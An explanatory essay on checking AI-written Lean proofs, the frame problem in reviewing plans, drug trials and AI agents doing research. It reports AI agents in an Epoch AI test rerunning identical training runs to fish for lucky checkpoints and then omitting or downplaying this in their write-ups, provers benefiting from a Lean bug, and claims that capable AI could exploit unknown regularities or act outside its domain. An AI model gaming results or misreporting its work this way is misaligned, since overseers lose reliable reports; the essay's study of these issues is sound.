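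The paper's figure of *m* + 4 derivatives comes from writing *F* as a sum of waves, one for each pair *k* of whole numbers. Controlling that many derivatives of *F* makes the waves shrink at least as fast as 1/|*k*|^(*m*+4), where |*k*| is the size of the pair. Solving for φ can multiply each term by about |*k*|, and taking *m* derivatives can multiply it by about |*k*|^*m*, which leaves terms of about 1/|*k*|³. The number of pairs of size about *r* grows in proportion to *r*, so the total behaves like the sum of *r* × 1/*r*³ = 1/*r*², which is finite. With only *m* + 3 derivatives, it would behave like the sum of 1/*r*, which is infinite. The Lean proof uses terms of about 1/|*k*|⁴, whose sum is also finite, but this requires one more derivative of *F*.

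The Lean lemma is weaker because it assumes more. The Lean proof still reaches the final theorem, since it relies on its own lemmas, not the paper's. Bastounis and colleagues found a second mismatch in an estimate of the effect of pressure. The Lean version has a different bound and a different argument for it, and neither bound can simply replace the other.

Such differences are to be expected, because an AI system formalizing a proof revises its Lean code until the kernel accepts it. The system uses the written proof as a guide, but the kernel does not check whether the code keeps the original reasoning. In a school-level example, the researchers asked ChatGPT to formalize a proof that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative for *x* ≥ −1. The claim is true, but their proof relied on the false factorization (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)². ChatGPT returned a valid Lean proof based on the correct factorization,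 (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1), so the passed check did not show that the written proof was correct.

Bastounis and colleagues accept that OpenAI's Lean code establishes the Navier–Stokes theorem, and they don't claim that the written proof is wrong. They question only whether the Lean code verifies the written argument, and conclude that the paper needs the same peer review as any other. The mismatch doesn't affect whether the theorem is true, but it matters to a mathematician who wants to use the paper's lemma for something else, because the Lean code supports only the version with *m* + 5.

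They also argue that no general method can do this kind of comparison reliably. Translating mathematical prose faithfully requires resolving its ambiguities, and they argue that this is harder than the halting problem, which is to decide whether a given program will ever stop. No program can do that in all cases. Their result is about arbitrary texts, so it is still possible to carefully compare a single paper with a single Lean proof, as they did.

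### Axioms and hidden gaps

Lean code can compile even when part of a proof is missing. Authors can write `sorry` in place of a proof they have not yet found, and Lean then treats the unproved statement as an axiom. A later theorem that depends on that statement looks complete in the editor. The Lean Language Reference therefore recommends a command that lists every axiom behind a theorem, including those its lemmas use.

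The list of axioms should contain at most three names. `propext` makes two statements equal if each implies the other. `Quot.sound` makes objects equal when a mathematician has chosen to treat them as equivalent, such as the fractions 1/2 and 2/4. `Classical.choice` picks an element from any nonempty collection. Any other name needs an explanation. It may mark a gap in the proof or an assumption the author added. It may also mean that Lean ran a calculation as compiled code and accepted the result without checking it, in which case the proof also depends on the compiler being correct.

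Lean's three axioms and its rules could in principle contradict each other, in which case every statement would be provable. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) cites a 1997 result by Benjamin Werner that offers some reassurance. Werner showed how to translate the usual axioms of set theory into a logic like Lean's, and how to translate a version of that logic back into set theory. The second translation requires additional axioms for "inaccessible cardinals", infinite sets too large to build from smaller ones by the usual operations. A contradiction in that version of the logic would therefore also be a contradiction in this stronger set theory. Nobody can rule that out absolutely, since Kurt Gödel proved that a consistent system of this strength cannot prove its own consistency. But mathematicians have studied these axioms for decades without finding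 a contradiction, and they already take much of the same risk in ordinary mathematics.

A success message can also be wrong. In Lean versions before 4.20, a bug outside the kernel could make Lean report success for a theorem the kernel had never checked. Ammanamanchi and colleagues identify at least three proofs claimed for the AI prover DeepSeek-Prover-V2 that benefited from this bug. They expect models trained by reinforcement learning to exploit any loophole that increases their reward. Joachim Breitner, who works on Lean, is less worried about deliberate cheating. In *Riemann con leche* (2026), he writes that he has not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit bugs in Lean unless someone had asked it to. Both views may be right, because a model can learn to repeat whatever earns a reward without searching for a bug.

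### Several kernels and a fixed task

Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026) that people working with AI in July 2026 found bugs in Lean's kernel that let false proofs through, and that Lean's developers fixed them. Independent kernels should catch such bugs, but one of them, nanoda, had also accepted one of the false proofs, a supposed refutation of the Collatz conjecture.

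In *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026), Lawrence Paulson, who created the proof assistant Isabelle, argues against storing explicit proofs for a second check. He knows of no case in which an independent checker caught an error that had got past a proof assistant's kernel. He compares storing the proofs to towing a spare car that fails to start when the first one breaks down. He prefers the older LCF design, which doesn't need to keep them.

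De Moura replies that the false proof needed two unrelated bugs in two programs, and that nanoda's developers had already fixed theirs. Only a week-old copy of nanoda accepted the proof. Soon afterwards, a researcher at OpenAI used a cybersecurity AI to find more mistakes in the official kernel, and nanoda caught all of them. This is good evidence that a second kernel helps, although the mistakes were found through a deliberate search, not in a proof that someone had seriously put forward.

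A second kernel helps more if it differs from the first. The kernel lean4lean closely follows the official one and had the same bug. If two kernels each had a one in a thousand chance of accepting a certain false proof, and their errors were independent, the chance of both accepting it would be one in a million. If one were an exact copy of the other, the chance would still be one in a thousand.

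*Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) reports that Lean now comes with four kernels besides the official one. One of them, con-leche, has a formal proof that it never accepts a contradiction, provided that the set theory used in the proof is consistent. Anthropic's Claude wrote both the kernel and the proof under Breitner's supervision. The official kernel checked the proof, so the argument is slightly circular. An error in the compiler could still affect the running program. Two unrelated compilers are unlikely to contain the same bug, so Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into Rust and proved that the translation follows the same checking method.

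In November 2026, Levent Alpöge published an AI-written Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. People who rushed to check the proof used the new kernel, con-leche, which can check all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds. But some projects are already more than twenty times as long as Mathlib, and de Moura writes that the current way of using external kernels doesn't scale to the billion-line libraries that people now propose.

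Additional kernels can't help if the submitted file has changed the meaning of the statement. Suppose a file redefined the notation *a*ⁿ so that it always stood for 1. The line that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem would then mean that 1 + 1 is not 1, and every kernel would rightly accept a proof of it. This is why the Lean manual recommends comparator, which checks each submission against a trusted task file. It would reject the altered file because its definition of *a*ⁿ differs from the one in the task file.

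According to the manual, comparator's users still have to assume that Lean's logic is sound, that comparator and its sandbox work correctly, and that no single bug affects all the kernels. They must also assume that the task file, with everything it imports, expresses what its author meant. Users can reduce the other risks with more kernels and better software, but only someone who knows the intended theorem can judge whether the file states it.

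### What people still have to judge

People have to read the statement and every definition it depends on, directly or through other definitions, but they can skip the lemmas and any definitions that occur only in the proof. If an agent introduces a badly chosen concept halfway through the proof, its lemmas about that concept may not help to prove the fixed statement, but they can't change what the statement means.

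The part left for human judgement, the statement and its definitions, is usually far smaller than the proof. Anthropic's first proof of Fermat's Last Theorem has about 13 million lines, while its statement takes one line and uses only basic arithmetic from the library. Axiom's code for the classification of finite simple groups has 5,600 lines of definitions, about one in every 7,700 lines. At 1,000 lines an hour, someone could read them in less than six hours. Checking them would take considerably longer, because the reader would have to compare each definition with the mathematical literature.

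Readers can also use the kernel to test a definition. For example, the smallest of the 26 exceptional groups has 7,920 elements. If the Lean definition is right, we should be able to prove that the group it describes has exactly that many. A failed test would reveal a mistake, and each passed test would rule out some possible errors in the definition. People have to choose the tests, since they know which facts about the group are well established.

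Reuse also reduces this effort. Once experts have examined a definition in Mathlib, thousands of later theorems can rely on it. New subjects don't have this advantage, and the Hodge conjecture shows how much reading may be needed before there is any proof. Someone similarly has to decide whether a software specification describes what its users need, but in mathematics the intended meaning is often settled before anyone starts to formalize it, and experts who disagree about a definition can usually find an example that settles the disagreement.

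## Why understanding each step of a plan does not reveal its effects

Plans have a composition rule too, and it is as strict as modus ponens. *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming* (Hoare, 1969) states it for programs. A program A leads from P to Q if, whenever P is true before A runs and A finishes, Q is true afterwards. If A leads from P to Q, and B leads from Q to R, then A followed by B leads from P to R. For example, filling a kettle leads from an empty kettle to a full one, and switching it on leads from a full kettle to boiling water, so filling it and then switching it on leads from an empty kettle to boiling water.

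Under this rule, if the descriptions of both steps are true, so is the description of the combination, and the same holds for a plan of a thousand steps. But R contains only what someone wrote down as the effect of B. Another of Hoare's rules allows a weaker conclusion, such as "the water is hot" instead of "the water is boiling". Neither rule allows the stronger conclusion that the water is boiling and nothing else important has happened.

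This matters little inside a computer, because Hoare's rule for the basic instruction also determines what stays the same. The instruction `x := 5` stores the number 5 under the name *x*. To find out whether a statement will be true afterwards, we replace *x* with 5 in the statement and check whether the result is true beforehand. The statement *y* = 3 doesn't mention *x*, so the replacement doesn't change it. If *y* was 3 before the instruction, it is still 3 afterwards.

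Hoare wrote that one can in principle deduce from a program's text all the consequences of running it in a given environment. His rules assume that evaluating an expression has no side effects. If computing the new value of *x* also changed *y*, his rule for assignment would give a false result, and nearly every action outside a computer has side effects.

### A cold room and a gas heater

Suppose someone plans to warm a cold, draughty room in two steps. First they will seal the gaps around the windows and door, which stops cold air from coming in. Then they will light a flueless gas heater, which gives off heat. By the composition rule, the plan leads from a cold room to a warm one, and the room does get warm.

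Sealing a draughty room can also kill the people in it if they burn gas there. A gas flame uses up oxygen, and when oxygen runs short the gas burns incompletely and produces carbon monoxide, an odourless poison. The gaps used to let fresh air in and exhaust out, and sealing them stops both.

Both steps worked as described, and the person who carried them out understood them. But the plan left out the rule that a flame burning for long in a room without fresh air makes the air poisonous, which is not part of either step. Anyone who adds this rule reaches the opposite conclusion about the plan, even though the descriptions of both steps stay the same.

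A person can understand how to seal a gap without knowing that sealing it will cut off the heater's air, just as they can without thinking of the candles, charcoal grills and sleeping guests that also need air. If understanding a step included knowing its effects in combination with every other step, then understanding all the steps would be the same as understanding the plan, and inspecting them one by one would no longer save any work.

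### The frame, qualification and ramification problems

AI researchers ran into these difficulties when they tried to make programs reason about actions in formal logic. In *Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence*, McCarthy and Hayes (1969) described a program that would search for a strategy, prove that it achieved a goal, and then carry it out. They also described a simpler "Missouri program", with the motto "Show me", that checks each step of a proof supplied by a person and acts if the steps are correct. A Missouri program with the goal of warming the room would accept the heater plan, and the proof it checked would contain no error.

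McCarthy and Hayes named the frame problem, which is how to state what an action leaves unchanged without listing everything. They tried to prove that one person can get into conversation with another by looking up a number in the telephone book and dialling it. Their premises didn't ensure that the caller still had a telephone after looking up the number, or that the other person was still at home, so they had to add both facts. With *n* actions and *m* facts there may be *n* × *m* such additions, so 20 actions and 50 facts could require 1,000. For the heater plan, the additions would include the fact that sealing the gaps doesn't disconnect the gas.

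The usual remedy is to assume that an action leaves a fact as it was unless there is evidence to the contrary. *The Frame Problem*, an article in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, calls this the common sense law of inertia. Moving an object normally doesn't change its colour, and the law makes it unnecessary to say so. But the law has an open-ended set of exceptions, such as moving the object into a pot of paint.

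Even without unusual exceptions, inertia is hard to state correctly. In a well-known test case, someone loads a gun, waits, and fires at a turkey. *Logic-Based Artificial Intelligence* (2003), another article in the encyclopedia, explains that a simple version of the law allows two outcomes. Either the turkey dies, or the gun unloads itself during the wait and the turkey lives. Each outcome contains exactly one exception to inertia, so a program that only counts exceptions cannot favor the expected one. Later methods avoid this result, for example by ruling out changes that have no cause.

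The qualification problem concerns the conditions an action needs in order to work. McCarthy's *Circumscription* (1980) uses the example of crossing a river in a rowboat. The oars and rowlocks must be present and unbroken, and they must fit each other. Someone can always think of another condition to add. McCarthy and Hayes drew up a similar list for making a telephone call: the page may be missing, the caller may be blind, or the telephone company may have printed the wrong number. Likewise, the heater's gas bottle may be empty. In all these cases the plan fails to achieve its purpose, whereas the heater that poisons the room still warms it as its owner wanted.

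The poisoning is an example of the ramification problem, which is how to account for the indirect effects of an action. The encyclopedia's article on logic-based AI illustrates it with a suitcase that has two locks and opens only when both are open. Opening the right lock opens the suitcase if the left lock is already open, so nobody can describe one lock as opening the suitcase without mentioning the other.

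*Reasoning about Action Using a Possible Models Approach* (Winslett, 1988) gives an example even closer to that of the heater. A living room has two ventilation ducts in the floor, and a general rule states that the room becomes stuffy if objects block both. A newspaper lies on one duct, and a robot moves the television onto the other. The description of the robot's action gives only the television's new position, and the stuffiness follows from the general rule.

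Winslett's example also shows that knowing the rule may not be enough to determine the outcome. A program that assumes as little change as possible finds two outcomes. Either the room becomes stuffy, or the newspaper flies off its duct and the air stays fresh. Winslett considers both reasonable because the description does not specify the physics of the ducts. To exclude the flying newspaper, one has to add that changes of position are less likely than changes in the air.

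For the heater, the conclusion about the air depends on which rules are available:

| Rules available | Air after both steps |
|---|---|
| Written effects of the two steps | No conclusion |
| Written effects and the law of inertia | Still safe |
| Written effects, inertia, and the rule about flames and fresh air | Becomes poisonous |

The danger is in the middle row. Neither step's description lists an effect on air quality, so by the law of inertia the air stays as safe as it was. Without that law, however, nobody could show that the plan works, since the gas might have become disconnected while the owner was filling the gaps.

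### Why a new fact can overturn a plan but not a proof

New premises can't invalidate a proof because, as McCarthy explains, every line keeps its old justification. Logicians call this property monotonicity. Because of it, nobody has to recheck a theorem each time Mathlib gains a new lemma.

The conclusion that the heater plan is harmless is non-monotonic, meaning that new information can overturn it. It relied on there being no known rule by which the steps could spoil the air, so it no longer follows once someone supplies such a rule. The new rule is consistent with everything in the plan and contradicts only the unwritten assumption that nothing else was relevant.

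McCarthy demonstrates this with a puzzle. Three missionaries and three cannibals have to cross a river in a boat that holds two, and the cannibals must never outnumber the missionaries on either bank. Someone suggests walking half a mile upstream and crossing by a bridge, since nothing in the puzzle rules one out. When he hears the official solution, he objects that the boat might leak. Both possibilities are consistent with everything in the puzzle, and either would invalidate the usual reasoning.

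McCarthy proposed a formal rule called circumscription to exclude obstacles that a river-crossing puzzle doesn't mention. It lets one assume that the only things that can prevent the crossing are those whose existence follows from the known facts. This is safe in a puzzle, because puzzles by convention mention everything relevant. He writes that for real people on a real river bank, circumscription is only "a rule of conjecture".

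One can state the assumption as a premise, for example that nothing affects the air except the causes on a given list. An ordinary proof may then derive the plan's safety from that premise, and the proof will remain valid whatever anyone discovers. But if the list is incomplete, the premise is false, and the proof doesn't show that the plan is safe. A proof checker can't detect this error, for the same reason that it can't check whether a formal statement means what its author intended.

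Some researchers hoped to avoid the problem by using probabilities. McCarthy objected that people settle on the normal interpretation, without bridges or sea monsters, before they consider other possibilities or how probable those are. However, according to the encyclopedia's article on logic-based AI, by the end of the 1980s probabilistic methods had become practical and were clearly better than non-monotonic logic for many purposes.

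A planner can estimate how likely fumes are only after thinking of them. Before that, the planner can still make a general allowance for surprises, which may be a good reason for caution but gives no specific reason to open a window.

According to the same article, a mathematical proof has to cover every contingency, but someone making a plan can reasonably ignore some, as a traveller going to the airport ignores earthquakes and meteor strikes. Accepting a plan therefore carries a risk that accepting a proof does not.

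### Interactions between steps

The heater plan has only one pair of steps. A plan with 20 steps has 190 pairs, 1,140 groups of three and more than a million subsets in all. A reviewer who spent ten minutes on each could examine the pairs in 32 hours, but would need about 87 years of full-time work to examine every subset. Most subsets are harmless, and reviewers skip nearly all of them. When they skip one, they assume that nothing in it matters, and that assumption was wrong for the heater.

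Steps also interact with things that the plan doesn't mention. The encyclopedia's article on the frame problem describes a robot that takes a cup out of a cupboard. If there is a spoon in the cup, the spoon moves too. Many programs revise only the facts that an action directly concerns, a strategy that researchers call "letting sleeping dogs lie". This saves a lot of computation, but a robot that used it would lose track of the spoon.

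A planner may know the missing rule but not think of it. Many people know that a flame needs fresh air, but instructions for filling gaps don't remind them of it. The philosopher Jerry Fodor argued that anything could be relevant to the consequences of an action, and compared the difficulty to Hamlet's problem of when to stop thinking. His critics reply that people have limited time and make mistakes, so we shouldn't demand more of a machine. Fodor answered that this doesn't explain how to choose what to leave out. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, researchers have more or less solved the technical frame problem, but many philosophers still see this wider question about relevance as a threat to the idea that thinking is computation over sentences.

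### Laws that the reader doesn't know

Other surprises come from laws of nature that the reader of a plan has never heard of. The best-known example is an air conditioner shown to someone from the eleventh century. In *Cognitive uncontainability*, an entry on the AI alignment website Arbital, this person would understand how running cold river water over nearby surfaces could cool a house, but would not recognize a sketch of an air conditioner as a solution.

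An air conditioner compresses a gas, which makes it hot. The gas gives off heat outdoors and turns into a liquid. The liquid passes through a narrow opening into a region of low pressure, where it evaporates and becomes very cold. Air from the room cools as it blows over the cold pipes. A skilled eleventh-century metalworker could learn from a drawing how the parts are shaped and fit together, and still not expect cold air. According to a definition on the forum LessWrong, even someone who hit on the exact blueprint by chance would have no reason to expect it to work without knowing how pressure is related to temperature and how electricity can drive a compressor.

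Arbital calls an agent strongly cognitively uncontainable if it knows facts that we don't and can use them in strategies that we couldn't recognize in advance as successful. This is more than ordinary unpredictability. Nobody could predict every move of the chess computer Deep Blue without being able to play at least as well, but its opponents knew all the rules that determined whether a move was good, whereas the metalworker doesn't know the rules that make the air conditioner work.

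The heater and the air conditioner therefore involve different kinds of ignorance. In the heater's case, someone has failed to apply existing knowledge to the combination of steps. Going through the steps in pairs would probably reveal the danger, because many people know what a heater does in a sealed room. The same check wouldn't help with the air conditioner, since its effect depends on physics that nobody yet knows. The metalworker would have to learn the missing laws, preferably from someone who could demonstrate them, or build the machine and feel the air.

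In the air conditioner example, ignorance keeps people from foreseeing a benefit, but it can also keep them from foreseeing harm. The engineers who used chlorofluorocarbons in refrigerators and air conditioners from the 1930s onwards knew why these chemicals cooled, but nobody knew until the 1970s that they destroy ozone in the upper atmosphere.

Eliezer Yudkowsky applies a thirteenth-century version of the example to AI in a list of dangers published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). He expects highly capable systems to exploit regularities that people don't know about, especially in human minds, which we understand poorly. He also claims that people could not check any AI output powerful enough to be decisive. The example shows only that some workable designs are unrecognizable to a particular reader. It doesn't establish how common such designs are among the plans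 an AI would propose.

How well people can follow a system's strategies also depends on the domain. No player, however intelligent, can beat a person who knows basic tic-tac-toe strategy, because that person can play perfectly. Arbital adds that this is true only while the player is confined to the game. If it can reach the internet and pay a bystander to punch its opponent, the relevant domain is no longer tic-tac-toe.

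### Other people's reactions

People in the heated room may react to the plan's effects. Someone who finds the air stuffy may open a window and save everyone. If the owner has foreseen the danger and left one gap open, someone who feels a draught may tape it over. Both reactions are easy to understand, but we can't predict which to expect from the chemistry of combustion.

Reactions are especially hard to describe in advance because they can depend on the plan itself. If a landlord announces an inspection of the air vents, tenants may uncover them that morning and cover them again in the afternoon, so their past behaviour would be a poor guide to what the inspectors will see. People also change their behaviour when they learn of a forecast, sometimes to prove it wrong. Similarly, the naval Germany in Diplodocus's game succeeded because France misread the plan and left the border alone.

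### Scale and irreversibility

Sealing a room and running a gas heater in it can be harmless for an hour but deadly overnight. A room 4 metres long, 4 metres wide and 2.5 metres high contains 40 cubic metres of air, of which about 8.4 cubic metres, or 21%, is oxygen. A 4-kilowatt heater burns roughly 0.4 cubic metres of natural gas an hour and uses about 0.8 cubic metres of oxygen. If the room were perfectly sealed, the oxygen would fall to 18% in an hour and a half, which is about the level at which a sensor in many heaters of this type shuts off the gas. In a hall with ten times the volume, it would take 15 hours. The outcome depends on these quantities, but the descriptions of the two steps include none of them.

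Repetition has a similar effect. Suppose a government advises a million households to seal their rooms and use such heaters, and the plan has a one in 100,000 chance of killing someone in each household. A family that tried it for a winter would almost certainly notice nothing wrong, but the advice would cause about ten deaths. If the households also shared a cause of failure, such as a faulty batch of sensors, the deaths could happen at the same time.

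An oversight does more harm when its effects are irreversible, though irreversibility doesn't make those effects harder to foresee. For example, opening a window can clear toxic gas from a room but can't revive anyone the gas has killed. When planners can undo a step, they can tolerate a good deal of ignorance because they can correct unwanted effects as they appear.

### How far a more complete description helps

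The case against step-by-step inspection weakens as the description of the situation becomes more complete. In *Explanation Closure, Action Closure, and the Sandewall Test Suite*, Schubert (1994) approaches the frame problem by listing, for each fact, everything that could change it. In a simple world, for example, a wall changes colour only if someone paints or wallpapers it. If a complete list of everyone's actions includes neither, it follows by ordinary logic that the wall has kept its colour.

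The same method works for the heater. Suppose the air in a room becomes dangerous only if a flame burns without enough fresh air, someone releases a toxic substance, or too many people breathe the same air for too long. To prove that the air stays safe, the planner has to rule out each cause. This may be possible with a suitable air supply and a list of everything that happens in the room. Under the original plan, the planner cannot rule out the flame burning without enough fresh air, and so discovers the danger.

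Schubert applied the method to about a dozen standard test problems, including the shooting of Fred and the stuffy room. Ordinary monotonic logic was enough for all of them except one variant, in which a car won't start if someone has put a potato in its tailpipe. For that variant he suggests using probabilities. So conclusions about plans can have the security of a proof, provided that the lists are complete.

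These lists may be incomplete. The logician Raymond Reiter had shown how to derive them automatically by assuming that the known rules cover every way a change can happen. Schubert objects that this assumption fails in realistically complex settings and even in some simple ones. A robot that goes to a table may also end up next to a nearby chair, depending on the details of its route. Walls can change colour because someone tiles them or because they decay.

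Schubert nevertheless rejects the complaint that complete lists require godlike knowledge. Absolute certainty would, but "practical certainty" is often possible within a small space and a short time. For example, someone who stays in a room usually knows whether anyone has painted it. A planner can also make a list true by working alone or with helpers who can be relied on not to interfere. The planner still has to revise the list if it turns out that, say, a prankster was hiding in the closet.

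The gap between knowing a plan's steps and knowing their effects varies. There is none in tic-tac-toe and only a small one in a computer program, though Hoare noted that adding 1 to the largest number a machine can store may stop the program on one machine and give 0 on another. The gap is larger in a laboratory, where people control what enters the room, and much larger in a city, where thousands of people act on their own plans.

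People constantly carry out plans without listing all the effects and usually come to no harm, largely because they or others have carried out similar plans before. A novel plan has no such record as a whole, even if all its steps do. Pharmacologists can know a great deal about how each ingredient of a medicine acts and still need to test the medicine in patients.

Schubert's reversal also suggests that an inspection can achieve more by checking for specific harms. Ruling out one harm usually takes less knowledge than predicting everything a plan will do. A reviewer checking whether the air will stay safe needs a complete list of what can spoil air, but doesn't need to know what the heater will do to the wallpaper. But the inspection covers only the harms that someone thought to ask about. A reviewer who asked about fumes but not about fire could approve a heater that has a perfect air supply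 but stands next to the curtains.

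## Cases in which known parts were tested as a whole

In the late 1980s, American cardiologists tested a plan that combined two well-supported findings. Heart attack survivors often have premature heartbeats that start in the heart's damaged lower chambers, and those who have many are more likely to die suddenly. Several drugs could suppress these beats. Doctors already prescribed the drugs to many patients, hoping to prevent deaths, but as *Preliminary report* (1989) notes, nobody knew whether the treatment reduced the risk.

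### The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) began in June 1987 at 27 clinical centres. According to the American College of Cardiology's *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (2010), patients were eligible if they had had a heart attack between six days and two years earlier and had at least six premature beats an hour, with mild symptoms or none. The participants' average age was 61.

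Before the comparison began, patients tried the drugs encainide, flecainide and moricizine. According to Veeva's registry record, *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*, only those who responded went on to the next stage. The researchers had therefore confirmed the first step of the plan in each patient. They then randomly assigned these patients to a drug or a placebo, and neither the patients nor their doctors knew which.

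In April 1989 the researchers stopped giving encainide and flecainide because too many patients taking them had died. After an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on the two drugs (432 on encainide and 323 on flecainide) had died, compared with 26 of 743 on placebo, according to NEJM Journal Watch (1991).

| Cause of death | Encainide or flecainide (755 patients) | Placebo (743 patients) |
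|---|---|---|
| Irregular heartbeat | 43 | 16 |
| Other heart problems | 17 | 5 |
| Not related to the heart | 3 | 5 |
| All causes | 63 | 26 |

The death rate was 8.3% on the drugs and 3.5% on placebo, or about one extra death for every 21 patients treated. Ordinary medical practice would probably not have revealed this. A doctor with 20 such patients could expect one or two deaths in ten months with the drugs and about one without them, and would have seen the drugs make the premature beats disappear. Fainting, heart failure and new nonfatal heart attacks were about equally common in both groups, so there was no milder warning sign either.

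The plan failed partly because of a gap in its reasoning. People with fewer premature beats die less often, but it doesn't follow that a drug which removes the beats will prevent deaths, since damage to the heart may cause both. Anyone who wrote the plan out under Hoare's composition rule would have noticed that the two steps don't connect. This gap would explain why the drugs didn't help, but not why they more than doubled the death rate. They must have had another effect that neither finding covered, and the researchers could not say what it was.

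The trial continued with moricizine alone, in a new version called CAST-II. During the first 14 days of treatment, 17 of 665 patients on moricizine died or had a cardiac arrest, compared with 3 of 660 who received a placebo or nothing. The researchers stopped this version early too, in August 1991. The American College of Cardiology's *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial II* (2010) reports that in the long-term part of the trial, 49 patients on moricizine and 42 on placebo died or had a cardiac arrest from irregular heartbeats. A difference that small could easily be due to chance, so the clear evidence of harm comes from the first two weeks.

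A much smaller trial of a similar drug, lorcainide, had already produced the same combination of results. *Outcome based subgroup analysis* uses it as an example of how researchers can misread secondary measurements. In the sixth week, the doctors found severe irregular heartbeats in 2 of the 24 lorcainide patients they could still examine, and in 13 of 34 on placebo. By then, 9 of the original 48 lorcainide patients had died, compared with 1 of the 47 on placebo. The doctors concluded, correctly by the standard they had chosen, that lorcainide was effective against irregular heartbeats, and added that they had not designed the study to measure survival.

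*How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?* describes a disagreement between two philosophers of medicine about the wider lesson. Jeremy Howick uses these drugs to argue that doctors should trust trials over reasoning from mechanisms. Bennett Holman thinks drug companies' money distorted the evidence, and concludes that the case doesn't justify ranking trials above reasoning from mechanisms in general. If Holman is right, doctors' confidence in the plan came partly from marketing, and better reasoning about mechanisms might have raised doubts earlier. Doctors would still have needed the trial to learn how many patients the drugs killed.

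Flecainide's effect on survival also depends on the patient, so doctors have to establish it separately for people with different heart conditions. According to *Flecainide in Ventricular Arrhythmias*, guidelines still permit the drug for people without coronary or structural heart disease. The review questions whether CAST is strong enough evidence to withhold it from everyone else.

### AI-designed genomes and drugs

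In 2025, researchers at Stanford University and the Arc Institute used AI models to design complete genomes for bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria. They built nearly 300 of the designs, according to CAS, a division of the American Chemical Society. King, Driscoll and colleagues report in *Generative design of bacteriophages with genome language models* that 16 worked. The trade magazine Drug Target Review explains that working genomes are hard to design because their genes and other elements interact in complex ways.

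A success rate of 5% was good enough because a design that doesn't work just fails to produce a virus, so researchers can try hundreds and keep the few that succeed. A city can't try 300 bus networks. Even for genomes the method has limits. CAS expects that as genomes get longer, the number of designs researchers must build and screen will rise much faster than the cost of computing. A laboratory test of whether a virus grows also doesn't show what its consequences would be, which is why Drug Target Review also discusses the safety and security risks of designing genomes.

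New drugs are tested on people, which takes years. Phase 1 checks a drug's safety in a small group, Phase 2 is the first real test of whether it helps patients, and Phase 3 is a large trial to confirm the result. *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?*, a 2024 analysis that ProMarket attributes to Boston Consulting Group, was the first to compile success rates for AI-discovered molecules, covering about two dozen that had reached trials. How they compare with ordinary drugs depends on the choice of industry average. The analysis gives a higher Phase 2 average than the data firm PitchBook, whose figure is cited in BioSpace's *AI-Enabled Clinical Improvements Confirm Biotech Hype as Success Rates Rise*.

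| Share of drugs that succeed | AI-discovered | Ordinary |
|---|---|---|
| Phase 1 | 80–90% | 40–65% |
| Phase 2 | about 40% | 29% to about 40% |

According to the 2024 analysis, the Phase 1 results suggest that AI is very good at designing molecules with the properties a drug needs. Success in Phase 2 depends much more on whether acting on the chosen target in the body relieves the disease, and in that phase AI-discovered drugs do about as well as others, or somewhat better. This fits the pattern in CAST, where the drugs worked as designed but did not benefit patients.

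BioSpace notes that AI-focused companies had completed just ten trials. That is too few for firm conclusions. If four out of ten trials succeed, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 12% to 74%, a range that includes both industry averages.

As of October 2026, the US Food and Drug Administration had not fully approved any drug discovered or designed by AI, according to IntuitionLabs' *AI Drug Discovery FDA Approvals* (2026). The most advanced candidate is rentosertib, a treatment for a disease that scars the lungs. Insilico Medicine, its developer, has taken it as far as Phase 3 trials, where AI-discovered drugs have no track record yet. IntuitionLabs also reports that Schrödinger, which designs drugs by computer, halted work on a drug called SGR-2921 in August 2025 after it killed two patients.

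### Research projects by AI agents

A research project can also fail as a whole even when most of its steps are sound. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by the research group Epoch AI of whether AI agents could invent a training method as good as one that people had recently published. The published method, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, lets a model teach itself from its earlier mistakes. Epoch AI gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, neither of which had seen the method, 3,000 GPU hours each. The agents had no internet access and had to improve on a strong existing method.

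Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain after a correction for its method's much slower training, and 35% without that correction. Fable 5's technique brought no improvement. Even Sol's small gain seems to have come from earlier methods that it already had access to.

The agents' write-ups suggested otherwise. Both models had repeated nearly identical training runs, and their transcripts show that they knew this would inflate their scores. Fable 5 wrote that it was repeating runs "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the model that happened to score well. When identical runs vary randomly around an average, the best of ten typically scores about one and a half standard deviations above it, even if the method is useless. Fable 5's write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol's left them out. Both write-ups also described the methods as newer than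 they were.

Agents that knew the human method also failed to match it. GPT-6 Astra, a newer model whose training data probably included the published paper, scored highest by partly rebuilding the method. Fable 5.1 tried to rebuild it and gave up after several failed experiments. Fable 5 fell short even when the researchers gave it the text of the paper. The agents therefore had trouble turning a known idea into a working whole, as well as coming up with the idea.

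Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) left the goal more open in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They gave two agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the main question of one unpublished research paper each. One question was how the personas of language models are structured and how far people can control them. The other asked for a way to detect when data in tables has shifted away from what a model expects. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of model use and additional computing for experiments. The papers' authors then graded the work from 1 to 6, as if it were a conference submission.

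The authors rejected both results, with scores of 2 and 1, though they were impressed by the literature reviews and thought the initial hypotheses resembled their own early ideas. The agents did all the engineering. They repaired crashing machines, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers, while people helped only with matters such as a software bug, a deadline extension and a request for clearer writing. Nine of the eleven colleagues surveyed beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't resolve.

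The agents misjudged what their results showed. The one studying personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other tried a few signals from inside the model, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signal could help. Viet Nguyen, who graded the second agent's paper, called the inference a "proof by example". Each failed experiment may have been sound, but together they didn't support such a general claim.

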